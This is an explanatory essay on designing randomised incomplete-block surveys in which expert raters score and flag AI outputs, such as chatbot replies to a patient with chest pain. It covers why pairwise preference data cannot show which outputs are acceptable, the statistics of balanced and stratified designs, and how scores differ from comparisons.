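# Eliciting the range of acceptable AI outputs from expert raters with randomised incomplete designs

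## What are the experts asked to do, and why not just ask which output they prefer?

AI developers depend on people to judge what their models write. For example, a doctor reads a chatbot's reply to a patient, or a lawyer reads a draft clause, and the developer uses their judgment to test the model or train it further. Many prompts have several acceptable replies and several unacceptable ones, and competent professionals may disagree about a few in between.

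Researchers use a survey with a randomised incomplete design to identify the acceptable set, meaning the outputs that an expert, or a panel under a stated rule, would allow. They first collect candidate outputs, which are the model answers to a given prompt that the raters will judge. Each expert scores only a few of them, in random order, on a numeric scale, and separately flags any that are unacceptable. Other experts receive different selections, so the panel together covers all the candidates. If the outputs vary along one dimension, such as from relaxed to urgent advice, and the acceptable ones form an unbroken stretch of it, the acceptable set is an acceptable range.

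Most of the human feedback used in AI systems cannot establish which outputs are acceptable. It usually records which of two answers a person prefers, and people can pick one even when both are dangerous or both are fine.

### What a comparison leaves out

The usual procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater sees a prompt with two model answers and picks the better one. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) trace how this format developed: early work on language models had people choose among four answers, later projects moved to pairs, and developers pooled the choices of many crowdworkers. Developers use the pooled choices to train a reward model, a second model that takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a number. They then adjust the original model so that its answers earn higher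 numbers, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Some interfaces also record how strong each preference is, but in his book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert notes that developers have often reduced this to a win or loss before training. He adds that the winning answer is often only better than the alternative on the screen.

The reward model's numbers look like grades, but they come without a pass mark. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey of the field, set out why. Under the standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards, r(A) and r(B):

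P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Training adjusts the rewards to make the observed choices as probable as possible. If A has a reward of 2 and B has a reward of 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. The chance is still 73% if the rewards are −4 and −5. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the fit, so no number of comparisons can determine a zero point above which an answer is good enough. The constant can also differ between prompts, because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt.

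This matters when a system acts on the rewards. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers and the system outputs the one with the highest reward. On a hard prompt, that may only be the least bad of N bad answers. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, found that the number of such failures more than doubled as N rose from 1 to 32. To fix this, they let raters reject all the answers they are shown.

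Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public website for comparing models, has had a button of this kind since 2023. A visitor writes a prompt, reads two anonymous answers, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million of these votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. In the fourteen pairs that visitors judged often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. But the stronger model's share of the 2024 votes that picked a winner showed no trend, so the comparisons alone would not have revealed the change.

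Better models have since reduced the rejections. Peter Gostev of Arena reported in a 2026 talk, *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, that the rejection rate in contests between the top 25 models had fallen from 17–20% before reasoning models to about 9%. Without the button, a dataset would still have recorded a winner that the voter thought bad in roughly one vote in eleven.

Letting annotators reject both answers solves only part of this problem. The instructions for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a large open dataset of human preferences, let annotators mark that neither response is valid, but only for egregious failures. If both answers follow the prompt without a critical error, the annotator should pick a winner. According to Rho and Lee, an earlier dataset in the series excluded the pairs that carried this label. A vote for one answer also doesn't show whether the other was acceptable,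 and it often may be. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), Chua, Lee and colleagues had Malaysian participants judge three replies separately, and on 79% of prompts a majority accepted more than one.

Developers still have reasons to ask for comparisons, which are quick to collect and don't require agreement on what a number means. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey of feedback types, describes scores as noisier because people use scales inconsistently. Its analysis of the HelpSteer3 data found that scores added only modestly to what binary choices already showed about overall preference. Because that finding is about recovering preferences, it leaves open how much scores and flags help show what is acceptable.

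The Arena results are a more serious worry for measuring acceptability. If people's idea of "good enough" shifts as they get used to better models, the same verdict means different things in 2023 and 2024. Chen and colleagues studied anonymous visitors who wrote their own prompts, and a panel of professionals judging responses to one fixed prompt may well have more stable standards. Even so, a survey of this kind should report when it was run.

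### The survey from the expert's side

In an invented example, a patient writes to a medical chatbot: "I had a tight pain in my chest after my run this morning. It went away when I sat down. Should I do anything?" The researchers number nine candidate replies by how urgently they recommend seeking care. They sort the replies into three strata, or groups of similar replies, and every expert receives a fixed number from each.

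| Reply | Stratum | Advice to the patient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wait and watch | This is probably a strained muscle; carry on as normal |
| 2 | Wait and watch | Rest for a few days and see whether it comes back |
| 3 | Wait and watch | Stop running, keep a note of symptoms, and see a doctor if it happens again |
| 4 | See a doctor soon | Book a routine appointment in the next few weeks |
| 5 | See a doctor soon | See a doctor this week and do not exercise until then |
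| 6 | See a doctor soon | See a doctor today or tomorrow; call an ambulance if the pain returns |
| 7 | Go to emergency care now | Go to an emergency department now, even though the pain has passed |
| 8 | Go to emergency care now | Go now, do not drive yourself, and take a list of your medicines |
| 9 | Go to emergency care now | Call an ambulance immediately and stay on the line |

A physician on the panel reads the patient's message and a short set of instructions, then sees three of the nine replies, one at a time, without their numbers or strata. Reply 5 happens to come first, and the physician gives it 80 out of 100. Reply 9 comes next and seems excessive for a pain that has gone, so the physician gives it 45. The physician would not stop the chatbot from sending it, so leaves the flag blank. The physician gives the last one, reply 2, a score of 15 and flags it. The task takes a few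 minutes. Another physician rates replies 3, 4 and 7.

The score records how good the expert thinks a reply is, finely enough to separate a barely adequate reply from an excellent one. The flag records whether the expert would allow the reply, so the researchers don't have to guess which score means the expert would reject it. The order is random so that any advantage of coming first or last doesn't always go to the same reply. The strata ensure that every expert sees advice from across the full range of urgency, whereas a purely random draw might produce three versions of "wait and watch". The incomplete blocks (a block is the subset of replies that one expert receives) keep each expert's workload small while the panel still covers all nine replies.

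Suppose the same physician instead chooses between pairs of these replies. They prefer reply 3 to reply 2 but would let neither through, and they prefer reply 6 to reply 5 but would be happy with either. The data would contain only the preferences, not this difference in acceptability. More comparisons do not help much. Even a complete ranking of the nine replies leaves ten places where the line between acceptable and unacceptable could fall, from above the best reply, if none is acceptable, to below the worst, if all are. The ranking also need not follow the order of urgency. A physician may rank reply 6 first and put both 1 and 9 near the bottom, 1 because it is reckless and 9 because it wastes an ambulance, and only the flags would show whether those faults are equally disqualifying.

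### When experts are the right raters

Experts belong on the panel when an output's acceptability depends on something its readers cannot check. The patient in the example can tell whether a reply is clear and kind, but wrote in because they can't easily judge whether waiting three weeks for an appointment is safe.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) gives some idea of what goes wrong otherwise. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from three chatbots to patient-style questions. The lay ratings were uniformly favourable and barely differed between models. For ChatGPT, laypeople tended to find answers harder to understand when physicians judged them more accurate and complete, but for Gemini, lay trust rose with the physicians' ratings of accuracy. These correlations deserve little weight because there were only fifteen raters and the lay group was young. The uniformity of the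 lay ratings is more informative, since raters who are pleased with nearly everything cannot show where acceptable answers end and unacceptable ones begin.

Experts need not judge every quality of a reply. In *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026), patients rated how easy a reply was to understand, whether they would trust it and whether its tone reassured them, while medical professionals rated clinical accuracy, style and precision of language. A similar division would suit the chest-pain survey. Physicians can say how likely it is that a pain like this one signals heart disease, but they have no special authority on how much risk is worth accepting to avoid a night in a waiting room, which is partly for the patient to decide.

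For some prompts, the relevant knowledge comes from belonging to a community. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), native Arabic speakers rated how appropriate 9,738 model responses were for an Arabic-speaking audience. A linguistics professor who had never lived among Arabic speakers would have been less suited to this task. Three annotators, typically from different regions, rated each response. Annotators had to justify every rating in writing and spent an average of 25 minutes on the six responses to a prompt, about 2,000 hours in all.

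Professionals' time is even scarcer. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) followed a university team for twelve weeks as it built a chatbot to advise teachers. The teaching specialists who helped to shape and judge the chatbot had knowledge the developers lacked, but they reported fatigue with repetitive tasks. Such fatigue is a practical reason to give a physician three replies instead of nine.

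In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), evaluators compared pairs of answers from four clinical systems on five dimensions, rating their preference on a five-point scale for each. Even well-informed expert preferences do not establish whether a doctor could safely act on either answer.

### Evidence for the parts

No published study appears to combine all the features of the survey, though researchers have tested them separately. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) comes closest. Each expert received two scenarios, drawn at random from fifty in which people had asked for advice online. For each scenario, the expert saw four anonymous responses one at a time in random order, answered six rating questions about each, and then ranked the four. But because each expert rated all four responses to a scenario, the design was incomplete only across prompts.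 It also had no separate step for marking a response as unacceptable.

Other projects supply the missing acceptability verdicts and strata. Annotators for *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a benchmark of how models behave across cultures, mark each response as appropriate, inappropriate or unsure, and rate the degree of harm only for responses they mark inappropriate. This gives a clear verdict on every response but doesn't measure quality among the acceptable ones. In *SimuVerity* (2026), two engineering experts each rated the same thirty AI-built simulation models, drawn from five strata ranging from high automated scores to outright failures. Their rankings agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.87, but such agreement is easier to reach when a sample deliberately includes very good and very bad models than when it consists of borderline cases.

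Software is no longer much of an obstacle, because *PANEL* (2026), an open-source survey platform, lets researchers give each participant a subset of the items, vary the order and attach several questions to each item. Of the design's parts, incomplete blocks have the longest history outside AI. *Near-Balanced Incomplete Block Designs with An Application to Poster Competitions* (2018) covers conferences where each judge can visit only some of the posters. In its simulations, giving every poster a similar number of reviews worked better than assigning judges at random.

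## How is the work divided when no expert can rate every output?

The simplest plan is for every expert to rate every output. In *RAVEL* (2026), a study of how well language models write, annotators scored all nine texts for an instruction together, at $10 a set, and two annotators scored each text. Physicians could probably manage all nine chest-pain replies too. But the workload grows quickly with longer outputs, more candidates or more prompts. Creativity researchers typically ask each rater to score several hundred or several thousand responses. Forthmann, Goecke and Beaty discuss an alternative in which each rater scores only a planned subset.

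When experts rate different outputs, two outputs' average scores may differ because of the outputs themselves or because of who rated them. Statisticians have long faced the same problem in farming trials. In *Using graphs to find the best block designs*, Bailey and Cameron (2011) describe experiments that compare treatments across different fields, hospitals or days, which they call blocks. They treat the differences between blocks as an unavoidable nuisance. In the survey, the outputs are the treatments, and the set of outputs each expert rates is a block, because that expert's standards affect every score in it.

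### Counting the ratings

Five numbers describe a plan.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| v | Number of outputs |
| b | Number of blocks, which is the number of experts if each expert receives one block |
| k | Number of outputs in each block |
| r | Number of ratings that each output receives |
| λ | Number of experts who rate both members of a given pair of outputs |

Two equations connect them. Each of the b experts gives k ratings, so the total is bk. Each of the v outputs receives r ratings, so the total is also vr. Therefore:

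bk = vr

For the other equation, pick any one output. The r experts who rate it each rate k − 1 other outputs as well, which makes r(k − 1) companions in all. In a balanced design, every pair of outputs appears together equally often, so each of the other v − 1 outputs must turn up λ times among those companions:

λ(v − 1) = r(k − 1)

Suppose there are nine replies and each expert rates three of them. If each reply gets r ratings and each pair of replies appears together in λ experts' sets, then 8λ = 2r, so r = 4λ. The nine replies need 9r ratings in total and each expert gives three, so the number of experts is b = 9 × 4λ / 3 = 12λ. The smallest balanced plan has λ = 1, so it needs 12 experts, each reply gets four ratings, and each pair appears together in one expert's set.

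The statistician Ronald Fisher found that a balanced incomplete design also needs at least as many blocks as outputs, or b ≥ v. This is now called Fisher's inequality. The proof uses a table with a row for each output and a column for each expert, with a 1 where the expert rates the output and a 0 elsewhere. In a balanced design, no row is a weighted sum of the others, and a table with b columns can have at most b rows of that kind. Twelve experts for nine replies satisfy the inequality. But if researchers want 16 outputs in blocks of six, with every pair meeting once, the two equations give eight experts and three ratings per output. No such plan exists, because there are fewer experts than outputs. If every pair meets twice, 16 experts are enough.

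### One reply from each stratum

A balanced plan does not account for the strata. Researchers can use a grid to give every expert one reply from each stratum. Each cell stands for one expert, who rates the replies that label its row and column and the reply inside it.

| | Reply 4 | Reply 5 | Reply 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reply 1** | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| **Reply 2** | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| **Reply 3** | 9 | 7 | 8 |

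Row by row, the blocks are {1,4,7}, {1,5,8}, {1,6,9}, {2,4,8}, {2,5,9}, {2,6,7}, {3,4,9}, {3,5,7} and {3,6,8}. The physician in the example, who rated replies 5, 9 and 2, was assigned the block in the middle cell. Because 7, 8 and 9 each appear once in every row and every column, any two replies from different strata appear together in exactly one block. Adding the blocks {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {7,8,9} covers the pairs within each stratum, which otherwise never appear together, and produces the balanced plan with b = 12, r = 4 and λ = 1.

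To see what stratifying costs, suppose that every score is a sum of three parts:

score = quality of the reply + leniency of the expert + random error

Bailey and Cameron use this additive model for block designs in general. The model assumes a lenient expert adds the same number of points to every reply. As with the reward models described earlier, researchers can estimate only the differences between replies, not a pass mark.

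A comparison's efficiency measures how much precision it loses because the experts rate different subsets of the replies. It equals the variance the estimated difference would have if every expert rated every reply, divided by its actual variance, with the number of ratings per reply held the same. At an efficiency of 2/3, 90 ratings give the same precision as 60 would if every expert rated every reply.

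Take replies 1 and 2, which no expert in the nine-block plan rates together. Three experts rate reply 1, alongside 4 and 7, 5 and 8, and 6 and 9. Three others rate reply 2, alongside 4 and 8, 5 and 9, and 6 and 7. Each group of companions contains replies 4 to 9 exactly once, so researchers can compare 1 and 2 as follows:

1. For each expert, subtract the average score of the two companions from the score of reply 1 or 2. This removes the expert's leniency.
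2. Average the results over the three experts who rated reply 1, and do the same for reply 2.
3. Take the difference between the two averages. The quality of the companions cancels out.

If the error in a single score has variance σ², the result of each subtraction in step 1 has variance σ² + σ²/2 = 3σ²/2. The average of three has variance σ²/2, and the difference between two such averages has variance σ². If every expert had rated every reply, the difference between two averages of three ratings would have had variance σ²/3 + σ²/3 = 2σ²/3, so the efficiency is 2/3.

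Comparing the averages of two strata has the full efficiency of 1. Each expert rates one reply from each stratum, so subtracting one score from the other removes the expert's leniency without bringing in any further scores. Comparing two single replies from different strata, such as 3 and 6, has an efficiency of 3/4. In the balanced plan, every comparison has an efficiency of λv/(rk) = 9/12 = 3/4.

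Thirty-six experts could complete the nine-block plan four times or the twelve-block plan three times, and each reply would get 12 ratings either way. The table shows the standard error of each comparison in points on the 100-point scale, assuming the random error in a single score has a standard deviation of 15 points.

| Comparison | Nine blocks, four times | Twelve blocks, three times |
|---|---|---|
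| Averages of two strata | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Two replies from different strata | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Two replies from the same stratum | 7.5 | 7.1 |

Stratifying loses less than half a point here, but the loss is awkward because it affects replies in the same stratum. These replies are similar, and the line between acceptable and unacceptable advice could easily fall between two of them, such as replies 2 and 3.

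Under the balanced plan, a quarter of the experts see replies from only one stratum, a drawback that these figures leave out. A physician who sees only replies 1, 2 and 3 may spread them across the whole scale and give reply 3 a much higher score than it would have received next to reply 6. The additive model assumes that this doesn't happen. If it does, the stratified plan is better than its efficiencies suggest. The stratified plan seems the safer choice for a survey about the limits of acceptable advice.

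The running example uses the nine blocks three times, which takes 27 physicians and gives each reply nine ratings. With the same error of 15 points, the standard error of the difference between two replies is 8.7 points if they are in the same stratum and 8.2 if they are in different strata. Nine physicians who each rated all nine replies would produce the same 81 ratings and a standard error of 7.1. The incomplete design cuts each physician's work by two-thirds, but it needs three times as many physicians and loses some precision. Even nine ratings may be too few to judge a borderline reply confidently.

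The three rounds can use different trios. If the researchers shift the last stratum along by one in each round, so that 7 becomes 8, 8 becomes 9 and 9 becomes 7, the 27 experts together rate all 27 possible trios with one reply from each stratum. The efficiencies stay the same, and no reply always appears with the same other replies.

### Keeping the outputs comparable

Suppose the researchers instead use only the blocks {1,4,7}, {2,5,8} and {3,6,9}, and give each to nine experts. Like the plan above, this design has 27 experts, nine ratings per reply and one reply from each stratum in every block, but the experts who rate replies 1, 4 and 7 rate no others. If those three replies score 10 points lower than the rest, the replies may be worse or their nine experts may be stricter, and the researchers can't tell which from the scores.

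This allocation is disconnected. In a connected design, a chain of shared raters links any two outputs. Replies 1 and 2 never share an expert in the nine-block plan, but each shares one with reply 4, so researchers can compare them through it. As Bailey and Cameron explain, researchers can estimate every difference between treatments if the design is connected, but only some if it isn't.

A disconnected plan is easy to overlook because some of its results are sound. In the faulty example, each expert rates one reply from each stratum, so researchers can compare the strata as precisely as before. They only lose the ability to compare replies in different blocks, such as whether reply 2 is better than reply 1.

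Assigning experts to the blocks at random helps a little, since each group of nine will probably include both strict and lenient people. But if experts' leniency has a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference in average leniency between two groups still has a standard deviation of nearly 5 points, and no analysis of the scores can remove that difference. The risk is greater where existing teams each rate only their own material. In exam marking, *A Simulation Study of the Effect of Rater Designs on Ability Estimation* found that nested designs, which divide raters and examinees into separate groups, produced biased estimates of examinees' ability.

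Researchers can keep a design connected with relatively few ratings. Winsteps' *Judging Plans and Experimental Designs*, a guide from a maker of software for analysing ratings, begins with a plan in which 12 judges all mark three essays by each of 32 examinees, producing 1,152 ratings. It then describes a linked plan with 180 ratings, and another with 96, in which only one judge marks each essay. Both smaller plans put all the judges and examinees on a common scale, but their measurements are much less precise.

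The 96-rating plan doesn't work for a survey of candidate outputs. It relies on every examinee having written three essays, which went to different judges, so each examinee connects the judges who rated those essays. Replies to patients aren't grouped this way, so if each reply got only one rating, no two experts would rate the same reply and nothing would connect their ratings.

A connected plan can still give imprecise comparisons. Four experts could connect all nine replies with the blocks {1,4,7}, {1,5,8}, {2,5,9} and {3,6,9}. To compare reply 4 with reply 3, the researchers would have to compare 4 with 1, 1 with 5, 5 with 9 and 9 with 3. Each step uses two scores, so the errors of eight scores add up and the variance is 8σ². The nine-block plan uses just over twice as many experts and reduces the variance to 8σ²/9, one-ninth as much. Having few links between blocks also makes it harder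 to estimate how strict each expert is.

### What to randomise

The numbers in the list of blocks are slots, and within each stratum the researchers randomly assign replies to them. If replies 1 and 3 swap slots, the block {1,4,7} becomes {3,4,7}, the set that the other physician in the chest-pain example rated. Random assignment prevents researchers from choosing, knowingly or not, which replies appear together. A mediocre reply may look good beside a reckless one, so someone who hoped that a particular reply would do well could otherwise place it with worse ones.

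The researchers also assign blocks to experts at random. If they assigned them in order of sign-up and the cardiologists signed up first, the cardiologists would get the first three blocks, which all contain reply 1. Its score would then reflect cardiologists' standards, and whoever signed up last would rate reply 3.

In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2026), two of four raters scored each consultation. The researchers balanced the assignments within each language, but one rater could work only in Chinese. On a five-point scale, the AI system led human audiologists by 1.75 points in Chinese and 0.91 in English. The Chinese-only rater had given it the largest lead. Without that rater, the Chinese lead fell to about 1.3, which roughly halved the gap between the languages. The researchers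 could not tell whether this rater was unusually severe or, as a native speaker, noticed more. All four raters scored the AI system higher, which supports the main result, but the gap between the languages could partly reflect who rated each one.

Where experts come in recognisable types, it makes sense to restrict the random assignment so that each type rates every output. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, six clinicians rated 90 chatbot conversations. The raters rotated so that one of the two psychologists and two of the four counsellors or therapists judged each conversation. A similar restriction could work for the chest-pain plan because it has three complete rounds. If nine general practitioners completed one round, nine emergency physicians another and nine cardiologists the third, every reply would get three ratings from each specialty. The researchers would still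 assign the blocks at random within each specialty.

Finally, the researchers randomise the order in which each expert sees the replies. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), participants each spent around 60 hours on their ratings, typically over a month. The researchers ordered the responses with a balanced Latin square, a set of sequences in which every item appears equally often in each position and equally often immediately after each other item. This spreads any fatigue evenly over the models, but fatigue still adds to the random error. In the nine-block plan, researchers can arrange the orders so that each reply comes first for one expert, second for another and third for another.

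### Random draws and anchor outputs

Instead of using the template, researchers could have a computer randomly pick three of the nine replies for each expert. With 27 experts, the resulting design would almost certainly be connected. However, only 27 of the 84 possible trios contain one reply from each stratum, so about two-thirds of the experts would miss at least one kind of advice. Each reply would get nine ratings on average, but would have about a 7% chance of getting five or fewer. The poster-competition simulations mentioned earlier are also evidence against random assignment. Random draws are still convenient when nobody knows how many experts will take part, and the imbalance matters less as the panel grows.

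Another option is to have every expert rate the same one or two outputs, called anchors, and to divide the rest among the experts. Bailey and Cameron call a plan in which the same treatment appears in every block a queen-bee design. They say scientists tend to like such plans because scientists have learned to compare everything with a control.

In the chest-pain survey, every expert could rate reply 5 and two of the other eight replies. Twenty-eight experts would cover every pair of those eight once. Under the same assumptions as before, comparisons with reply 5 would have a standard error of 7.2 points, which is lower than in the 27-expert stratified plan. Comparisons among the other eight would have a standard error of 9.5 points, against 8.2 to 8.7 in the stratified plan. This would be a poor use of the experts' time, because a third of all the ratings would go to reply 5, which is probably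 acceptable to most physicians.

Anchors are more useful when there are too many outputs to rate each one more than once. DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat (2023), in *Many-Facet Rasch Designs*, compared ways of assigning raters to examinees. Standard errors were larger when only some examinees had two or more raters than when all had two. But when most examinees could have only one rater, the best way to link the scores was to have every rater score the same small set of examinees. A small panel with 500 candidate outputs to rate would face the same constraint.

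### Does the division of work change the result?

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, tested how the division of work affects rankings of machine translation systems. Professional translators marked the errors that 15 English-to-German and 13 English-to-Chinese systems made in translating 181 documents. Three translators judged every translation, producing nearly 140,000 ratings of short passages. The researchers then repeatedly drew subsets of these ratings to simulate smaller studies that divided the work differently.

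They measured each plan by its stable ranking probability, the share of pairs of simulated studies following that plan that agree. A pair agrees only if the second study ranks systems in the same order as the first wherever the first found a significant difference. For example, if the first finds that system A is significantly better than B, and C significantly better than D, the second must place A above B and C above D.

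For English–German, the probability was about twice as high when one translator judged all the systems' translations of a document as when the researchers placed no restriction on who judged what. An intermediate plan gave each translator the same number of translations from each system, but not necessarily of the same documents. It was much better than no restriction and generally worse than keeping each document's translations together. This is probably because translators differ in how they react to particular documents as well as in overall strictness. The result supports giving each physician several replies to the same patient, instead of one reply to each of several patients.

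For English–German, rankings were more stable when all the translators did equal shares, but for English–Chinese they were more stable when a few translators did most of the work. The English–Chinese translators agreed less about individual documents but more about the overall ranking, so any one of them who judged enough documents would reach much the same ranking as any other. Riley and colleagues still recommend equal shares, together with clear guidelines and training. The case for equal shares is stronger in a survey of acceptability, because if two physicians provide most of the ratings, the results mostly reflect what those two consider acceptable.

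On a fixed budget, rating many documents once each also produced more stable rankings than rating half as many twice. The survey should not adopt this approach, because it needs a verdict on each reply to find the acceptable set, and every misjudged reply is an error in the result. Researchers ranking systems average over documents, so a misjudged translation does little harm. Riley and colleagues note that they studied only rankings, not the absolute quality of a system. They also cite a 2015 study by Graham and colleagues, which concluded that crowdworkers' scores needed at least 15 ratings per item to match the true values well.

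The English–Chinese data also show that whether a plan is connected depends on what the researchers want to compare. Three translators judged one half of the documents and three others judged the other half. Every translator judged all 13 systems, so the researchers could safely compare systems, but they could not have used these ratings to tell whether the translations in one half were better than those in the other. For English–German, the researchers rotated seven translators through seven groups of documents, which linked all the groups.

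Expert evaluations from 2026 use parts of these designs. In *Evaluating the Performance of LLMs in Drafting NIH Data Management Plans* (2026), each expert reviewed three plans for handling research data: one supplied by the US National Institutes of Health, one written by a Llama model and one by a GPT model. The blocks have the same shape as in the chest-pain survey, with the source of the plan as the stratum, and every expert contributes to every comparison between sources. But the researchers assigned the three plans independently, so they could concern different projects, as in the intermediate design of the translation study. Some of the difference between two scores may therefore reflect the projects rather than the writers.

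*SurveyLens* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) balanced its assignments more fully. It asked 22 researchers from nine disciplines to compare literature reviews written by 11 AI systems. Each expert judged 50 pairs, five on each of ten topics, with both reviews in a pair on the same topic. The study spread the 55 possible pairings of systems across the experts, aiming to show each pairing in both left-to-right orders within every discipline. But three disciplines had only one expert, whose 50 judgments could not cover all 55 pairings even once.

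In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 patient scenarios, four for each combination of eight clinical domains and four levels of difficulty. Three psychiatrists from a panel of 54 checked each scenario. Later, 15 members of the panel scored transcripts of an AI system's interviews. Only one psychiatrist scored each transcript, so the researchers could measure how far the psychiatrists agreed about the scenarios but not about the transcripts.

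## What do the score and the flag each measure?

The physician in the running example scored reply 5 at 80, reply 9 at 45 and reply 2 at 15, and flagged reply 2. Researchers can read those scores as an order, as distances, or as positions relative to a standard.

| Reading | What 80, 45 and 15 mean | Changes to the scores that keep the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Reply 5 is better than reply 9, which is better than reply 2 | Any change that leaves the ranking the same |
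| Distance | Reply 5 beats reply 9 by slightly more than reply 9 beats reply 2 | Adding the same number to every score, or multiplying every score by the same positive number |
| Position | Each reply is some way above or below a standard | None, unless the standard moves with the scores |

Reading the scores only as a ranking requires the fewest assumptions. Squaring each score and dividing by 100 turns 80, 45 and 15 into about 64, 20 and 2. The ranking is the same, but the gap between the top two scores is now more than twice the gap between the bottom two.

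The precision calculations in the previous section treated the differences between scores as distances. To find the acceptable set, researchers need to know where each output stands relative to the standard for acceptability. They can't tell this from a score between 0 and 100 until someone specifies where on the scale that standard lies.

### Do scores and comparisons give the same order?

If scores at least rank responses, people who compare two responses directly should usually pick the higher-scored one. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested this with 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small early language model. Thirteen crowdworkers rated the responses one at a time from 1 to 7. Thirteen others saw them in pairs and picked the better one or called them equal. The researchers combined three people's judgements for each item, then turned the ratings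 into choices by counting the higher-rated response as the winner.

The ratings and the choices agreed poorly, matching on 40.6% of the pairs. They would have matched on about 33% if they had been unrelated but had the same proportions of wins and ties. In most of the disagreements, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. Both methods picked a winner in 41.5% of pairs, and in about a third of those (14.2% of all pairs) they picked opposite winners.

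Some of this is ordinary disagreement between people, because different people did the two tasks. Bansal and colleagues found only 62.7% agreement between a fourth worker's choices and the majority choice of the other three, counting half a point when just one side called a tie. The form of the question probably matters too, because when they gave both tasks to a single judge, the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo, its ratings and choices disagreed on 58% of about 42,000 pairs, with opposite winners in 9%.

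The two methods disagreed partly because many of the responses were close in quality. Pairs on which the methods picked opposite winners had smaller rating gaps than pairs on which they agreed. People also seemed to attend to different qualities depending on the method. In one example, people who compared two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while people who rated them separately marked the denser one down for its density and for straying from the instructions. In a further test, people rated two responses shown side by side. Their ratings ordered the responses differently from the separate ratings on 58% of pairs, so seeing an alternative may change people's judgment even when they use the same scale.

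The form of the question also affected which training data looked better. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its choices, and used each to select the best of 64 responses. When people chose between the selected responses and a reference model's, the choice-based reward model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-based one by 5.3. When people rated the responses instead, the choice-based model raised it by 4.3 points and the rating-based one by 5.

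Researchers shouldn't assume that scores and comparisons are interchangeable, even though physicians working from clear instructions may well be more consistent than crowdworkers judging a weak model in 2023, and a 100-point scale would produce fewer ties than a 7-point one. The chest-pain survey shows replies one at a time, which suits its purpose because the patient will see only one reply.

### Can a score measure how much better one answer is?

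Developers often need to know more than the order. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give an example with three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and model B has slightly better wording on the other two. B wins two of the three comparisons, but if the medical correction is worth 100 units and each improvement in wording is worth 0.2, A is far better overall.

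They prove that no training method that uses only comparisons can always find the best available model. The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose two models differ on only two prompts. The first model is better on prompt 1 and the second is better on prompt 2.
2. Imagine two developers who agree about which response is better on each prompt. One cares more about prompt 1 and the other about prompt 2, so they want different models.
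3. The developers would answer every comparison identically. A training method would therefore receive the same data from both and select the same model.
4. That model is the wrong one for one of the developers.

The theorem rules out a guarantee but doesn't show that comparisons usually lead to the wrong model. Developers could also try to infer distances from how often people prefer one response to another, as the Bradley–Terry–Luce model does. Whitfill and Slocum object that nearly everyone would prefer a response without a spelling mistake to an identical one with it, and accurate medical advice to dangerous advice, so the model would treat these two improvements as equally large.

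The researchers measured distances directly by asking people how much they would pay. For each pair of responses, a labeller chose the better one and stated the most they would spend to receive it instead of the other. Five labellers made more than 25,000 of these judgments, and stating an amount reportedly made each one take roughly 6–10% longer. Because some people name larger sums than others, the researchers divided each labeller's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts.

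The clearest test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so a labeller could say which model they preferred overall. Training on the amounts selected the labeller's preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method that trains a model on choices without a separate reward model, did so in 83.3%. The two methods selected different models in 48 cases.

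Full-scale training gave weaker evidence. In 51.6% of new pairs, the model trained on amounts favoured the response that people preferred. The figure for DPO was 51.1%, and guessing would give 50%. Weighting each pair by the amount at stake raised the figures to 56.7% and 52.8%. DPO did better where the responses differed mainly in style. The results also depended heavily on one training setting. At another value, training on amounts gave 65% and DPO 50%, and at a third, both gave 34%.

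There are three reasons to be cautious about treating the stated amounts as distances. The labellers never paid anything, although Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier research suggesting that stated and paid amounts aren't very different. Labellers agreed with each other on only about 67% of a small shared set. Dividing by each person's standard deviation assumes that everyone cares equally strongly on average, so it scales down the amounts of someone who does care more.

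There is even less reason to think that a score from 0 to 100 measures distance. Whitfill and Slocum reject ordinary rating scales because a rating of 5 out of 5 isn't meaningfully five times as good as 1 out of 5. The social psychologist Muzafer Sherif, in *Some Needed Concepts in the Study of Social Attitudes*, also describes how about 300 students sorted 114 statements about the social position of Black Americans by how favourable the statements were. Students with strong views put a disproportionate number into the extreme categories, especially the one opposite their own position, and moved neutral statements more than clearly worded ones. If physicians with strong views do the same, a 30-point gap may mean a large difference to one physician and a small one to another.

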